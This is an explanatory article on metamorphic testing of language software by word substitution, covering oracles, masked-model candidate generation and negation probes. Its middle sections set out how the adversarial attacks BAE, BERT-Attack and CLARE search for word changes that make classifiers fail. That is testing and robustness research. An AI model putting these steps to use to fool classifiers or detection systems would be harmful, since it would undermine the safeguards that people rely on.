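# Testing natural-language systems by word substitution, and how the language model limits the tests

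## Background: testing language software without an answer key

Word-substitution testing is a way to find faults in software that handles human language, such as translators, sentiment classifiers and question-answering systems. A tester replaces one word in an existing sentence, runs the software on both versions and checks whether the two outputs match or differ as they should. In many tools a pretrained language model proposes the new word, and a bad choice can make the test report a fault that isn't there.

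*Structure-Invariant Testing for Machine Translation* (He, Meister and Su, 2019) describes an error in Google Translate. Google Translate correctly translated "I live on campus with smart people" into Chinese, and did so again when "cute" replaced "smart". When "tall" replaced "smart", the Chinese meant "I live on campus, I am tall". The paper's tool compares the grammatical structures of the two translations and reports the pair if they differ by more than a set amount. The tool doesn't need a correct Chinese translation to compare against, but a person still has to read the report.

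In such a test, the translator is the *system under test*. The tester changes a *seed sentence* to make a *follow-up sentence*. The *generator* is the language model that proposes the new words, here BERT, which Google researchers published in 2018. Each word it proposes for a position is a *candidate*.

### The oracle problem

In software testing, an *oracle* is whatever determines whether an output is correct, such as a formal specification, an earlier version of the program, or a person looking at the screen. Barr, Harman and colleagues point out in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* that nearly four decades of advances in generating test inputs automatically do not settle whether the resulting outputs are right. Without an automatic oracle, a person has to check every case by hand, a difficulty known as the oracle problem.

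The lack of an answer key is a serious problem for language software. The usual way to evaluate a translator is to collect sentences that already have human translations, then score the machine's output by how many short word sequences it shares with the human version. BLEU is the best-known score of this kind. He and colleagues object that such scores can easily overlook grammatical errors. They also work only for sentences that somebody has already translated, so a tester who wants to use this morning's news must first have someone translate it.

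The answer key for a classifier is a set of labels, such as "positive" or "negative". Writing a label takes less effort than writing a translation, but Terragni (2026) argues in *From Untestable to Testable* that failures in software built on language models can be so sparse, and so sensitive to phrasing, that real confidence often requires millions of inputs. At a minute each, labelling a million sentences would take more than 16,000 hours. Teams that build on a pretrained model also tend to have no labelled data, because they never needed any for training. When a task has several acceptable outputs, as summarising does, two annotators can reasonably disagree about the same output.

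### Metamorphic relations

Metamorphic testing partly avoids the need for an answer key by checking a program's outputs against each other. Chen, Cheung and Yiu introduced it in *Metamorphic Testing* (1998) with examples from ordinary programs, including one that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. In a large network, it is hard to confirm that a route is the shortest. But if every link runs both ways, the shortest distance from A to B must equal the shortest distance from B to A, so the tester can run the program again with the endpoints swapped. If the two distances differ, the program has a bug, even if nobody knows the true distance.

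The rule that connects the two runs is a *metamorphic relation*. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, define it as an implication from a relation between inputs to a relation between outputs:

$$R_i(x_1, \ldots, x_n) \Rightarrow R_o(f(x_1), \ldots, f(x_n))$$

Here $f$ is the system under test and $x_1, \ldots, x_n$ are two or more inputs. A word-substitution test usually has just two, the seed sentence $x_1$ and the follow-up sentence $x_2$. The test should report a fault when the input relation $R_i$ holds and the output relation $R_o$ does not.

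Some relations require the output to stay the same. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, give the example of a classifier that labels sentences positive, neutral or negative. The seed sentence is "The movie is good" and the follow-up is "The movie is excellent". The input relation is that the new word preserves the sentiment of the old one, and the output relation is that the two labels match. Requiring equal outputs would be wrong if the classifier instead gave a score from 0 to 100, because "excellent" ought to score higher than "good".

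Other relations require the output to differ. In *Machine Translation Testing via Pathological Invariance*, Gupta, He and colleagues start from the idea that sentences with different meanings should not have the same translation. In one of their seed sentences, the situation at a border "is now a near system wide meltdown". When they replaced "meltdown" with "development", they got the same Hindi translation, which means that the situation is now "a nearby system". Both translations were wrong, and the test caught the error because they were identical.

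Cho and colleagues collected 191 such relations from 44 papers. The most common kind was "same output", followed by "different output". These relations appeal to testers because, as Terragni notes, someone can define a relation once and then apply it to any number of sentences without labels.

A relation is only a partial oracle, because a system can get both sentences wrong in the same way and still pass a test that expects the same output. Cho and colleagues measured this by running about 560,000 tests on three large language models, using labelled datasets. In roughly 27% of the tests, the answer to the seed input was wrong but the relation held. In about 10%, the answer was wrong and the relation failed, so the relations missed most of the wrong seed answers. In another 11%, the relation failed although the seed answer was correct, probably because the second answer was wrong or the test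 itself was faulty.

A test can fail because the test itself is faulty, since the output relation is only expected to hold when the input relation does. Cho and colleagues compare the language case with a program that squares numbers, where $x$ and $-x$ should give the same result. A computer can negate a number exactly, so the input relation always holds. "Replace a word with a synonym" is much looser. A person or a program has to pick the synonym, and if the choice is poor, there is no reason to expect the output relation to hold.

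### Where the new word comes from

Early tools took replacements from synonym lists or from fixed word vectors. Garg and Ramakrishnan (2020), in *BAE*, argue that synonym rules often produce words that are out of context or unnaturally complex, and that readers spot them easily. A word vector is a list of numbers computed from the words that appear near a given word in a large body of text. Two words count as similar if their vectors point in nearly the same direction, as measured by the cosine of the angle between them, $v_1 \cdot v_2 / (|v_1||v_2|)$. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Automatic Testing and Improvement of Machine Translation*, accepted a pair of words only if this cosine exceeded 0.9 in both of two separately trained sets of vectors, and collected 131,933 pairs.

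But a fixed vector is the same wherever the word appears. "Fork" and "plate" might have similar vectors, since both appear in text about meals. In an example from He and colleagues, a tester who relies on that similarity turns "He came to a fork in the road" into "He came to a plate in the road". Sun and colleagues were aware of the general problem (their example is "a good one" becoming "a good another") and used a grammatical parser to discard any sentence in which the new word was a different part of speech from the old. That check would not catch the "plate" sentence, because "fork" and "plate" are both nouns.

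A *masked language model* chooses a word based on the sentence around it. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) popularised the design. Before the model processes text, a program splits the text into *tokens* from a fixed vocabulary, which has 30,000 entries in BERT. The program usually keeps a common word as one token and splits a rarer word into subwords, so "unbookable" might become "un", "book" and "able".

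Training then works like a fill-in-the-blank exercise. The training program picks 15% of the token positions in a passage at random and hides most of them behind a special mask token. For each chosen position the model computes a score for every entry in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The result is a probability distribution over the whole vocabulary: so much for "fork", so much for "bend", very little, one hopes, for "plate". Training adjusts the model to give more probability to the token that was really there. Srinivasagan, Hartung and Georges (2026), in *Entropy-aware Masking for Masked Language Modeling*, write the quantity that training tries to make small, the *loss*, as

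$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MLM}} = -\sum_{i \in \mathcal{M}} \log P_\theta(t_i \mid \mathbf{T}_{\mathcal{M}})$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of hidden positions, $t_i$ is the original token at position $i$, $\mathbf{T}_{\mathcal{M}}$ is the passage with the masks in place, and $P_\theta$ is the probability that the model computes with its current parameters $\theta$. If the model gave the original token a probability of one half, that position adds about 0.69 to the loss. If it gave the token only one chance in a hundred, the position adds about 4.6.

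BERT's mask token never appears in ordinary text, so a model trained to make predictions only at masks would be poorly prepared for later use. Devlin and colleagues therefore put the mask at only 80% of the positions chosen for prediction. They put a random token at another 10% and left the last 10% unchanged, and the model had to predict the original token in every case. The training text was a collection of books with about 800 million words and the English Wikipedia, with about 2.5 billion.

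The words on both sides of the gap matter. After "He came to a", "plate" is still possible. The words "in the road", to the right of the gap, rule it out, but a model that reads only from left to right would not have them yet. For this reason, He and colleagues chose BERT. They expected that a well-trained masked model would very probably produce a grammatical, meaningful sentence, but acknowledged that the new word would not necessarily mean the same as the original.

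*Large language models*, which power today's chatbots, usually learn to predict the next token from the tokens before it, and they write text from a prompt one token at a time. A tester can therefore ask one in plain words to rewrite a whole sentence, whereas a masked model fills in gaps the tester has made.

### Valid tests, false alarms and precision

A *valid test* is a follow-up sentence that is acceptable language and meets the condition its metamorphic relation assumes. The plate in the road fails the first requirement. *AEON* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2022) gives an example that fails the second, in which a testing tool changed "frustrating" to "sparkling" in the film review "Ultimately this is a frustrating patchwork". The new sentence reads well enough, but the test assumes that the sentiment is still negative, and it isn't. The tool took its words from a knowledge graph, so this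 problem is not limited to language models.

Suppose a classifier labels the sparkling patchwork "positive". Because the expected label was "negative", the test reports a fault, even though the classifier was right. This is a *false alarm*, a reported fault where the system under test behaved correctly. Huang and colleagues define it as a case where the true label of the follow-up sentence differs from that of the seed sentence and the software outputs the follow-up's true label.

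When a bad substitute word makes a test invalid, the test can miss a real fault as well as raise a false alarm. If the classifier had labelled the sparkling patchwork "negative", it would have been wrong, but the test would have passed it.

Whether a substitute word is bad also depends on the relation. The sentiment test needs a word that keeps the feeling of the sentence, but the tests of Gupta and colleagues need one that changes its meaning. A synonym is wrong for those tests because a translator may correctly give "good talk" and "nice talk" the same translation.

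*Precision* is the share of reported faults that are real. If a tool reports 100 faults and a person confirms 70 of them, its precision is 70%. Precision matters because metamorphic testing is meant to reduce human checking, and a person has to check each false alarm.

Precision figures from different studies are hard to compare because the counting rules vary. Gupta and colleagues counted a report as false whenever the word-replacement method had produced a follow-up sentence with a grammatical or semantic error, before they looked at the translation. In the study by He and colleagues, a report was more generously counted as correct if the seed sentence or any of the top few follow-up sentences in the report had a faulty translation. The 99% precision given by Sun and colleagues is the share of their generated inputs that were valid, rather than the share of reports that were correct.

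Gupta and colleagues call a good masked language model "critical" for their approach, but a test can also go wrong when it compares outputs. Cho and colleagues checked a sample of reported failures by hand and found that badly altered inputs were the most common cause of false alarms, but many others came from the comparison. For instance, their program sometimes treated two ways of answering "unknown" as different answers, which better altered inputs would not have fixed.

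## How a masked language model generates a test sentence

Most word-substitution tests that use a masked language model follow the same seven steps. In an invented example, a sentiment classifier correctly labels the hotel review "The staff were friendly and the room was clean" as positive. The metamorphic relation is that replacing a word with another of the same sentiment should not change the label.

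1. Choose a position. Here the tester picks the last word, "clean".
2. Mask the word. The generator receives "The staff were friendly and the room was", followed by the mask token.
3. Take the *k* most probable candidates. In this example *k* is eight.
4. Discard unsuitable candidates. The tester's filters remove the original word, any word that isn't an adjective, and any word that a dictionary lists as an opposite of "clean".
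5. Insert the rest. Five candidates remain, which gives five follow-up sentences, such as "The staff were friendly and the room was tidy".
6. Run the system under test on each follow-up sentence.
7. Compare the outputs. The test reports a fault wherever the label differs from the seed sentence's label.

The probabilities and labels in this table are illustrative. No model produced them.

| Candidate | Probability (illustrative) | Filter's decision | Classifier's label (illustrative) |
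|---|---|---|---|
| clean | 0.24 | discard: original word | |
| comfortable | 0.13 | keep | positive |
| spacious | 0.09 | keep | negative |
| nice | 0.06 | keep | positive |
| small | 0.04 | keep | negative |
| dirty | 0.03 | discard: opposite of "clean" | |
| upstairs | 0.02 | discard: adverb | |
| tidy | 0.02 | keep | positive |

Of the two faults the test reports, the one for "spacious" is real, since a spacious room is a good thing. The one for "small" is probably a false alarm, because a guest who mentions a small room may well be complaining. The filters accept "small" because it is an adjective and isn't the opposite of "clean".

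He and colleagues used a similar procedure to test translation. They masked each noun and adjective in turn, but no other words, to avoid strange or ungrammatical sentences. They kept the top candidates with the same part of speech as the original word, and changed only one word per follow-up sentence.

### Which word to replace

Huang and colleagues count the possible tests by multiplying the number of words in the sentence by the size of the vocabulary. The nine-word hotel review and BERT's 30,000 entries give about 270,000 one-word changes, nearly all of them useless. Choosing positions reduces the number of words to replace, and the generator reduces the number of replacements to try for each.

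The simplest policy is to mask each token in turn. *Intent-Based Mutation Testing* (2026), which alters plain-language descriptions of what a program should do, does this for every token except punctuation. A tester with less time can pick tokens at random.

Alternatively, the tester can start with the words that matter most to the system under test. To rank the words, the tester deletes or masks each one in turn and records how far the probability of the correct label falls. Deleting "clean" from the hotel review might lower the probability of "positive" from 0.97 to 0.80, while deleting "the" would barely change it. This method requires the system's probabilities, so a tester who sees only labels or a translation can't use it.

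Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *BERT-ATTACK*, measured the effect of ranking words by importance before replacing them. Their classifier decided whether the second of two sentences followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and it was normally right 85.1% of the time. Accuracy fell to 7.9% when their program replaced the most important words first, to 20.2% when it replaced words in random order, and to 27.2% when it replaced the least important words first. Starting with the most important words also meant changing fewer words overall, 8.8% compared with 12.2% in random order.

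Those figures count any wrong label as a success for the program, even if the old label no longer fits the new sentence. Chen and Besenk (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, counted only failures that also passed automatic checks of meaning and fluency. On average, 4.63% of tests that altered the most important word produced such a failure, compared with 3.91% of tests that altered a random word. Ranking words by importance looks much less useful when invalid tests are excluded, although the two studies aren't directly comparable because Chen and Besenk's tests changed one word and used a large language model to do the rewording.

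### Getting candidates

When a word is masked, the generator has only the context to work from, and many different words often fit. In Li and colleagues' example, "I like the cat", "dog" fits just as well once "cat" is hidden. They therefore left the word visible and took BERT's predictions for that position, expecting candidates closer in meaning to the original. BERT can do this because its training included positions where the original word stayed in place. The original word will often top the list, so the tester has to skip it. Leaving the words visible also takes less computation, since one run of BERT gives candidates for every position.

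The value of *k* sets how many candidates the tester takes from the top of the list. Li and colleagues found that a larger *k* made their program succeed more often, while an automatic similarity score for the altered sentences fell by less than 2%. But a fixed *k* doesn't adjust to how quickly the probabilities drop. After "once upon a", nearly all the probability should go to "time", and a list of 50 candidates would be mostly words that don't fit. A tester can instead keep every candidate above a minimum probability. Li and colleagues tried such a cut-off on film reviews, and it made little difference. The classifier's accuracy under attack was 12.4% with the cut-off and 11.4% without it.

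Zgreabăn, Deoskar and Abzianidze (2025) used a stricter rule in *MERGE*. They took 200 candidates from each of several masked models, then kept only those at least as probable as the original word. Only 10–30% survived. No candidate would survive in the hotel review, because the original word, "clean", is at the top of the table. They also dropped any seed sentence pair with fewer than 20 variants. The drawback is that the tests come mostly from sentences where the original word was a slightly surprising choice.

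Words that the vocabulary splits into pieces need separate treatment, because one mask stands for one token. Zgreabăn and colleagues skipped them. Li and colleagues took the top *k* predictions for each piece and listed every combination. For a three-piece word and a *k* of 48, there are 48³, or 110,592, combinations, most of which aren't words. They ranked the combinations by perplexity, a score that is lower when a language model predicts the text better, and kept the top *k*. Skipping split words weakened their program only a little, reducing the tested model's accuracy on restaurant reviews to 7.1% instead of 5.1%.

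### Discarding candidates and making several changes

In an example from Garg and Ramakrishnan, BERT suggests replacing "good" with "bad" in "the food was good". A part-of-speech filter would allow this because both words are adjectives, but an antonym dictionary would catch it. A broader check converts the original and new sentences into vectors and discards the candidate if the vectors' similarity falls below a set limit. Raising the limit removes more unsuitable candidates but also some valid ones, which leaves fewer tests.

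Some tasks need their own rules for choosing replacement words. Zgreabăn and colleagues tested whether a model could infer "only one boy swims" from "two poodles and a boy swim". They replaced the same word in both sentences, so a candidate had to fit both. They also banned any word already in the sentences. Otherwise "boy" could become "poodle", and the first sentence would describe three poodles swimming, which would make "only one poodle swims" false.

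If a tester changes only one word, it's clear which change caused the failure. Changing several words makes a failure more likely, but it also makes the follow-up sentence more likely to be invalid. If each replacement independently has a 90% chance of being harmless, the chance that four replacements are all harmless is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. Garg and Ramakrishnan found that, on a set of short questions, their attack stopped improving once it had changed 40–50% of the words, where 50% was only three or four words.

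### Sampling tests or searching for failures

In the hotel example, the tester used *sampling*, which means choosing the follow-up sentences before seeing any of the classifier's answers. The alternative is *searching*, in which the program uses the system's outputs to decide what to try next and stops when it finds a failure. A search might try the candidate replacements for "clean" and stop as soon as one changes the label. If none did, it would keep the candidate that most lowered the probability of "positive", then move on to "friendly".

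Sampling and search measure different things. Suppose a classifier gets 2% of follow-up sentences wrong, independently of each other. Sampling would give a failure rate of about 2%. A search that tries 50 candidates for one word has a 64% chance of finding at least one failure ($1 - 0.98^{50}$), and a search that tries 50 candidates for each of five words has a 99% chance. The sampled figure estimates how often the classifier fails on this kind of sentence, while the search figure is the chance that a search will find a failure near a given seed sentence.

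For each sentence pair, Zgreabăn and colleagues drew 20 variants at random for each class of word, and repeated the draw ten times. They counted a pair as correct only if the model got a chosen share of its variants right. This is stricter than averaging over all the variants, but the model's answers did not affect which variants it received.

Searching for the word that most lowers the probability of "positive" also tends to pick out bad tests. "Small" lowers it partly because "small" really is less positive than "clean", and a perfect classifier would lower it too. The search will therefore choose "small" over "tidy". The filters have to work even though the search tends to select the bad substitutions they miss.

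Chen and Besenk's results fit this account, although these tests deleted a word instead of replacing it. Deleting a random word from a film review changed one classifier's label in 12.10% of tests, and deleting the most important word changed it in 17.57%. After the checks of meaning and fluency, the figures fell to 1.17% and 1.71%. Using the classifier's own outputs to choose the word added more than five percentage points of apparent failures, but only about half a point of failures that passed the checks. The checks also rejected some tests that people judged valid, so the 1.17% and 1.71% figures may be too low.

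### BAE

BAE, BERT-Attack and CLARE, all from 2020, search for small changes to an input that make a model fail while a person would still give the original answer. Their designers presented the three methods as *adversarial attacks*. Huang and colleagues treat such attacks as a kind of software testing, since the altered sentences can serve as test cases.

BAE, the method of Garg and Ramakrishnan, starts with a sentence, its correct label and a classifier that outputs probabilities. It deletes each token in turn to measure its importance, then works through the tokens from most to least important. For each one:

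1. BAE masks the token in the current version of the sentence and takes BERT's 50 most probable candidates.
2. It discards candidates with a different part of speech, and any that bring the sentence's similarity to the original below 0.8. The similarity is the cosine between two sentence vectors.
3. It runs the classifier with each remaining candidate in place.
4. If any candidates change the label, BAE returns the one whose sentence is most similar to the original, and stops.
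5. If none do, it keeps the candidate that most reduces the probability of the correct label and goes on to the next token.

The attack fails if BAE runs out of tokens to change. BAE masks the current version of the text each time, so later candidates can fit with earlier changes.

Besides replacing a token in this way, BAE can insert one to the left or right of an existing token, choose between replacing and inserting, or do both at the same place. The part-of-speech filter applies only to replacements, since an inserted word has no original to match. Against a BERT classifier for Amazon reviews, replacement alone cut accuracy from 96% to 36%, insertion alone cut it to 20%, and choosing between the two cut it to 11%. BAE searches for changes that fool the classifier, so the 60-point drop from replacement doesn't mean that 60% of ordinary rewordings would fool it.

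### BERT-Attack

BERT-Attack measures importance by masking a word instead of deleting it. Li and colleagues write the importance of word $w_i$ in sentence $S$ as

$$I_{w_i} = o_y(S) - o_y(S_{\backslash w_i})$$

where $o_y$ is the classifier's raw score for the correct label and $S_{\backslash w_i}$ is the sentence with a mask in place of $w_i$. The program keeps only a set percentage of the words, those with the highest importance. It then runs BERT once on the whole sentence, with nothing hidden, and stores the top *k* predictions for every position.

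The program works through the important words in order, starting with the most important. For each one, it removes very common words such as "the" from the list of candidates, and for sentiment tasks it also removes antonyms. If the vocabulary splits the word into pieces, the program builds candidates from combinations of pieces, as described above. It tries the candidates in order and stops at the first one that changes the label. If none does, it keeps the candidate with the lowest score for the correct label and moves to the next word. The attack fails if the program runs out of important words before the label changes.

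BERT-Attack differs from BAE in two ways that affect the quality of its sentences. It generates all its candidates from the seed sentence, so replacing "friendly" doesn't change the candidates for "clean". It also stops at the first success, whereas BAE compares all the successful candidates for that word and picks the one that keeps the sentence most similar to the seed sentence. Li and colleagues relied on BERT to keep the sentences fluent and used no part-of-speech filter. One of their published examples changes "i highly recommend it" to "i inordinately recommend it", which changed a film review's label from positive to negative. Most readers would still call the review positive, so the new label is a real error, though few people would write the sentence.

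### CLARE

A different group, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020), introduced the third method, CLARE, in *Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack*. CLARE has three actions: Replace masks one token, Insert adds a mask after a token, and Merge replaces two neighbouring tokens with a single mask. In a news story about a "cybersecurity chief", CLARE could replace "cybersecurity" with "surveillance", insert "technology" between the two words, or merge both into "administrator". Merge applies only to noun phrases, because this gave more grammatical results.

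For each action, CLARE builds a set of candidates:

$$\mathcal{Z} = \{z' \in \mathcal{V} \mid p_{\text{MLM}}(z' \mid \tilde{\mathbf{x}}) > k,\ \text{sim}(\mathbf{x}, \tilde{\mathbf{x}}_{z'}) > \ell\}$$

Here $\mathcal{V}$ is the vocabulary, $\tilde{\mathbf{x}}$ is the sentence with its mask, and $\tilde{\mathbf{x}}_{z'}$ is the same sentence with candidate $z'$ filled in. $k$ is now a minimum probability instead of a number of candidates. *A Context-Aware Approach for Textual Adversarial Attack* (2022) gives CLARE's settings as 0.005 for $k$ and 0.7 for the similarity limit $\ell$. With that $k$, every candidate in the hotel table would pass the probability test.

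From each set, CLARE picks the candidate that most lowers the classifier's probability for the correct label. It does this for all three actions at every position, always starting from the seed sentence, and keeps only the best action at each position. Then it applies these actions, strongest first, until the classifier's label changes or it reaches a limit on the number of actions. Keeping only one action per position prevents it from merging "New York" into "Seattle" and then replacing "Seattle" with "Boston".

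CLARE therefore ranks finished changes, whereas BAE and BERT-Attack rank the words they are about to remove. A word can strongly affect the classifier's output and still have no damaging replacement. On a set of news stories, CLARE succeeded 66.7% of the time when it could only replace words, compared with 63.4% for BERT-Attack. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the ranking, but the two programs also used different language models and different rules for choosing candidates, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. CLARE succeeded 68.1% of the time with insertion alone, 47.2% with merging alone, and 79.1% with all three actions.

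The same experiments measured the effect of each limit. Without the similarity limit, the success rate rose from 79.1% to 82.4%, and the average similarity fell from 0.76 to 0.70. To remove the probability limit, Li and colleagues drew 200 words at random and applied only the similarity limit. The success rate rose to 95.7%, but the perplexity of the sentences nearly doubled, from 86.0 to 162.8, and similarity fell to 0.61. So the language model's main contribution was to exclude words that would have fooled the classifier but made the sentences unnatural.

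Unlike replacement, insertion can reverse a sentence's meaning while leaving every original word in place. In one of CLARE's examples, a character says a magic word "but nothing happened", and the second sentence mentions that the spell didn't work. CLARE inserted "unexpected" to make the first part "nothing unexpected happened", and the classifier's answer changed from "neutral" to "contradiction". The new answer may be wrong, but it may also be right, since the new sentence suggests that the spell worked.

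### What testers still use

All three methods are still used as standard tests, and TextAttack, a software library of published attacks, includes a ready-made recipe for each. *WADBERT* (January 2026) used all three on a classifier that detects attacks on websites by reading web requests rather than prose. The classifier's accuracy ranged from 63.23% to 83.92% under the paper's full set of attacks. The paper warns that an altered request with a high similarity score may no longer be valid, or may no longer be an attack.

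However, the recipes now differ from the originals, so two studies that report results for "BERT-Attack" may not have run the same test. TextAttack now limits BERT-Attack to 8 candidates by default, down from 48 in the original, to keep the running time manageable. For a word in three pieces, that would cut the combinations from 110,592 to 512. *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (2025) describes BERT-Attack as masking the word before generating candidates, an approach that BERT-Attack's designers rejected.

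Newer methods keep only some of these choices. *RL-ATTACK* (2026) still ranks words by importance, takes a fixed number of candidates for each, and keeps the most damaging ones until the label changes or it reaches a query limit. But it trains its own generator. *A Context-Aware Approach for Textual Adversarial Attack* keeps CLARE's three actions and replaces its one-path search with a beam search, which carries several partly altered sentences forward at once. Chen and Besenk keep the importance ranking but drop mask filling.

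Sampling continues alongside these searches, mostly in software testing. Cho and colleagues' catalogue includes mask substitution for nouns, verbs and adjectives. The output must usually stay the same, but for translation the two outputs need only have a similar structure.

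## Why a likely word may be a bad replacement

Suppose one reviewer writes "The film was wonderful" and another writes "The film was terrible". If a tester masks the last word of each review, the two inputs become identical, so a masked language model must return the same candidates in the same order for both. "Great" may well be near the top. It would be a good replacement in the first review, but in the second it would reverse the reviewer's opinion.

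A language model can propose a word that reverses a sentence's meaning because its training loss depends only on the probability it gives to the token that was actually there. Suppose that "The film was" continues with "good" 6% of the time in the training text and with "bad" 4% of the time. The average loss is lowest when the model gives "good" a probability of 0.06 and "bad" a probability of 0.04. Lowering the probability of "bad" because it is the opposite of "good" would make the predictions worse. Better training brings the model's probabilities closer to these shares, so "bad" remains a candidate to replace "good".

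In practice, opposites can appear next to each other among a model's top predictions. Ettinger (2019), in *What BERT is not*, gave BERT the sentence "Most smokers find that quitting is very", with a mask at the end. The larger version's top two predictions were "difficult" and "easy".

The same applies to names and numbers. In *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, Kassner and Schütze (2019) list BERT's top three completions of "Anatoly Alexine was born in the city of" as "Moscow" (which is correct), "Kiev" and "Odessa". They also point out that a language model represents "Newton was born in 1641" and "Newton was born in 1642" similarly, although at most one is true.

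The rest of the sentence can reveal some of what the mask hides. If the review continues "and we left after twenty minutes", the generator is much less likely to propose "wonderful". But ranking words by importance tends to select words whose meaning nothing else in the sentence repeats, so the generator fills the positions where the context helps least.

Leaving the word visible, as BERT-Attack does, helps only a little. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, took words that an earlier attack had replaced in news stories, collected BERT's top 30 candidates for each, and sorted them using WordNet, a database of word senses. With the word masked, the 30 candidates included, on average, 0.08 synonyms in the right sense, 0.36 synonyms in another sense, 0.06 antonyms and 0.57 other forms of the same word. The remaining 28.93 were none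 of these. With the word visible, synonyms in the right sense rose to 0.14 and antonyms to 0.09.

WordNet is a strict test of synonymy, and Chiang and Lee didn't ask people to rate the 28.93 other words, some of which may have been usable. The low antonym count probably also reflects the material, since most of the nouns and names in a news story have no listed opposite. In text like this, a bad candidate usually has a different meaning rather than the opposite one.

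### Ungrammatical, implausible or different in meaning

A replacement can break the grammar. In an example from Huang and colleagues, BAE changes the opening of a review from "I went to Danny's this weekend to get an oil change" to "My gone to work this weekend to do an oil change". Once BAE has put in one bad word, it chooses later replacements to fit the damaged sentence.

Other replacements keep the sentence grammatical but produce something that nobody would write. BAE replaced "charged" with "indicted" in "Is it OK to leave an iPhone plugged into the charger after 100% charged?" The two words are synonyms in a legal context. A good language model should give "indicted" a tiny probability in a sentence about phones, but BAE considers 50 candidates, and a list that long can include some very unlikely words.

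The hardest bad replacements to spot are fluent and plausible but change the meaning. In another of the BAE examples, the system under test had to judge how "British action wouldn't have mattered" relates to "British action would have made a big difference", which contradicts it. BAE changed "British" to "Welsh" in the first sentence only. This removed the contradiction, because Welsh action could have been useless while British action was decisive. Replacing the word in both sentences, as Zgreabăn and colleagues did, would have preserved the contradiction.

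A better language model should reduce the first two problems, because language models learn to estimate how likely text is, and ungrammatical or implausible sentences are unlikely. Likelihood gives no such grounds for rejecting "Welsh", because "Welsh action wouldn't have mattered" is an ordinary sentence.

### The same replacement can be valid for one test and invalid for another

The metamorphic relation determines whether a change of meaning matters. A classifier should label the seed sentence "The film was good" as positive, and the table shows whether each replacement for "good" gives a valid test under each of three relations.

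| Replacement | Translations should have the same structure | Sentiment label should stay the same | Translations should differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| nice | valid | valid | invalid |
| bad | valid | invalid | valid |
| French | valid | invalid | valid |
| goods | invalid | invalid | invalid |

Of the three comparisons, comparing sentence structure is the most tolerant of changes in meaning. When He and colleagues changed "smart people" to "tall people", the sentence was about different people, but a translator should still give both translations the same structure. Their generator needs to produce grammatical, sensible sentences, which a masked language model is well suited to do.

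Some changes of meaning do not matter in a sentiment test. In an example from Huang and colleagues, "I watched the movie at home, it was nice" becomes "I watched the movie at cinema, it was nice". The place is different and the English is slightly off, but the review is still positive. The same change would invalidate a test of a question-answering system if the question was where the person watched the film.

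The translation tests of Gupta and colleagues need a replacement that changes the meaning, so "bad" is a good candidate and "nice" is a poor one. The same set of replacements can therefore produce mostly valid tests for one tool and mostly invalid tests for another. Missing information about the original word is a serious problem for a sentiment test but does little harm to a test of sentence structure.

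### Early probes of negation

A generator may also make poor use of the unmasked words. Researchers have studied this most with the word "not". A generator that gives "not" too little weight will suggest much the same words after "The film was not" as after "The film was".

To test whether BERT accounts for "not", Ettinger built 72 short sentences from the materials of a 1983 study of human readers, each with a true and a false ending. For "A robin is a", the true ending is "bird" and the false one is "tree". For "A robin is not a", they are reversed. Both sizes of BERT always gave the true ending a higher probability than the false one when the sentence lacked "not", and never did when it included "not". The larger model's top two endings for "A robin is not a" were "robin" and "bird". The 1983 study had found a similar pattern in people's fast electrical brain responses, although people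 who have time to think don't make this mistake.

BERT did much better on a few sentences that somebody might actually say, such as the one about smokers with "isn't" in place of "is". Ettinger attributes this to such statements being more common in the training text.

Kassner and Schütze inserted "not" or a similar word into fill-in-the-blank statements of fact, which gave them 42,867 negated sentences, and compared BERT's predictions for the original and negated versions. On the largest group, with about 20,000 facts, the larger BERT model predicted the same top word with and without the negation 45% of the time on average. It completed both "Birds can" and "Birds cannot" with "fly".

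Kassner and Schütze also tested whether BERT could learn negation if the training text contained enough of it. They trained a new model on an artificial language of 200 subjects and ten pairs of opposite adjectives, with equal numbers of positive and negative sentences. To do well, the model had to learn that something described as "good" is also "not bad". Its accuracy was 90% on sentences from the training text but only 20% on new ones. They then trained BERT on labelled examples to classify sentences as true or false, and its accuracy on new sentences was 100%. This suggests that such a network can learn how "not" and opposites work, but that filling in blanks is a poor way to teach it.

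Both probes have drawn criticism. Thousands of words would truthfully complete "A robin is not a", and none of them is especially likely, while the association between robins and birds is very strong. *The Self-Contained Negation Test Set* (Kletz, Amsili and Candito, 2024) removes the need for outside facts. It starts with texts such as "Jessica is a dancer who likes to smoke. She is happy to", followed by a mask, and keeps only those where the model repeats the first sentence's verb, here "smoke". It then negates one of the two sentences, which rules that verb out. Of the four models tested, only the larger version of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, behaved roughly as it should. The smaller BERT model mostly ignored the negation. All four ranked the ruled-out verb first in a significant number of cases.

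Another weakness of Ettinger's test was that it had only 18 sentence pairs. Shivagunde, Lialin and Rumshisky (2023), in *Larger Probes Tell a Different Story*, expanded it into two sets of 750 and 770 pairs and counted how often adding "not" changed a model's top word. For the smaller BERT model, the figure rose from 16.7% on the original pairs to 35.9% and 53.5% on the new sets, so "not" changes BERT's answer more often than the first results suggested. GPT-3, an early large language model, changed its top word in every pair, but the measure doesn't show how many of the new words made the sentence true.

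### What later models do

For a while, larger models handled negation worse. In *Language models are not naysayers*, Truong, Baldwin and colleagues (2023) gave models unfinished statements such as "An expectorant isn't a type of" and found that wrong endings became more likely as the models grew. The models also performed close to chance at telling synonyms from antonyms, a task on which BERT had reached 92.5% in an earlier study after training on labelled examples. Only the latest models trained to follow instructions did better than chance at reasoning with negation.

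*Inverse Scaling* (2023) describes a contest for tasks on which bigger models do worse. Zhengping Zhou and Yuhui Zhang entered multiple-choice questions such as "A beagle is not a type of", with "dog" and "pigeon" as the options. Small models scored near chance, and many larger ones scored below it because they had learned that beagles are dogs but didn't account for the "not". *Beyond Positive Scaling* (2023) reports that performance can fall and then recover as models get bigger, and that the model family and the wording of the prompt also matter.

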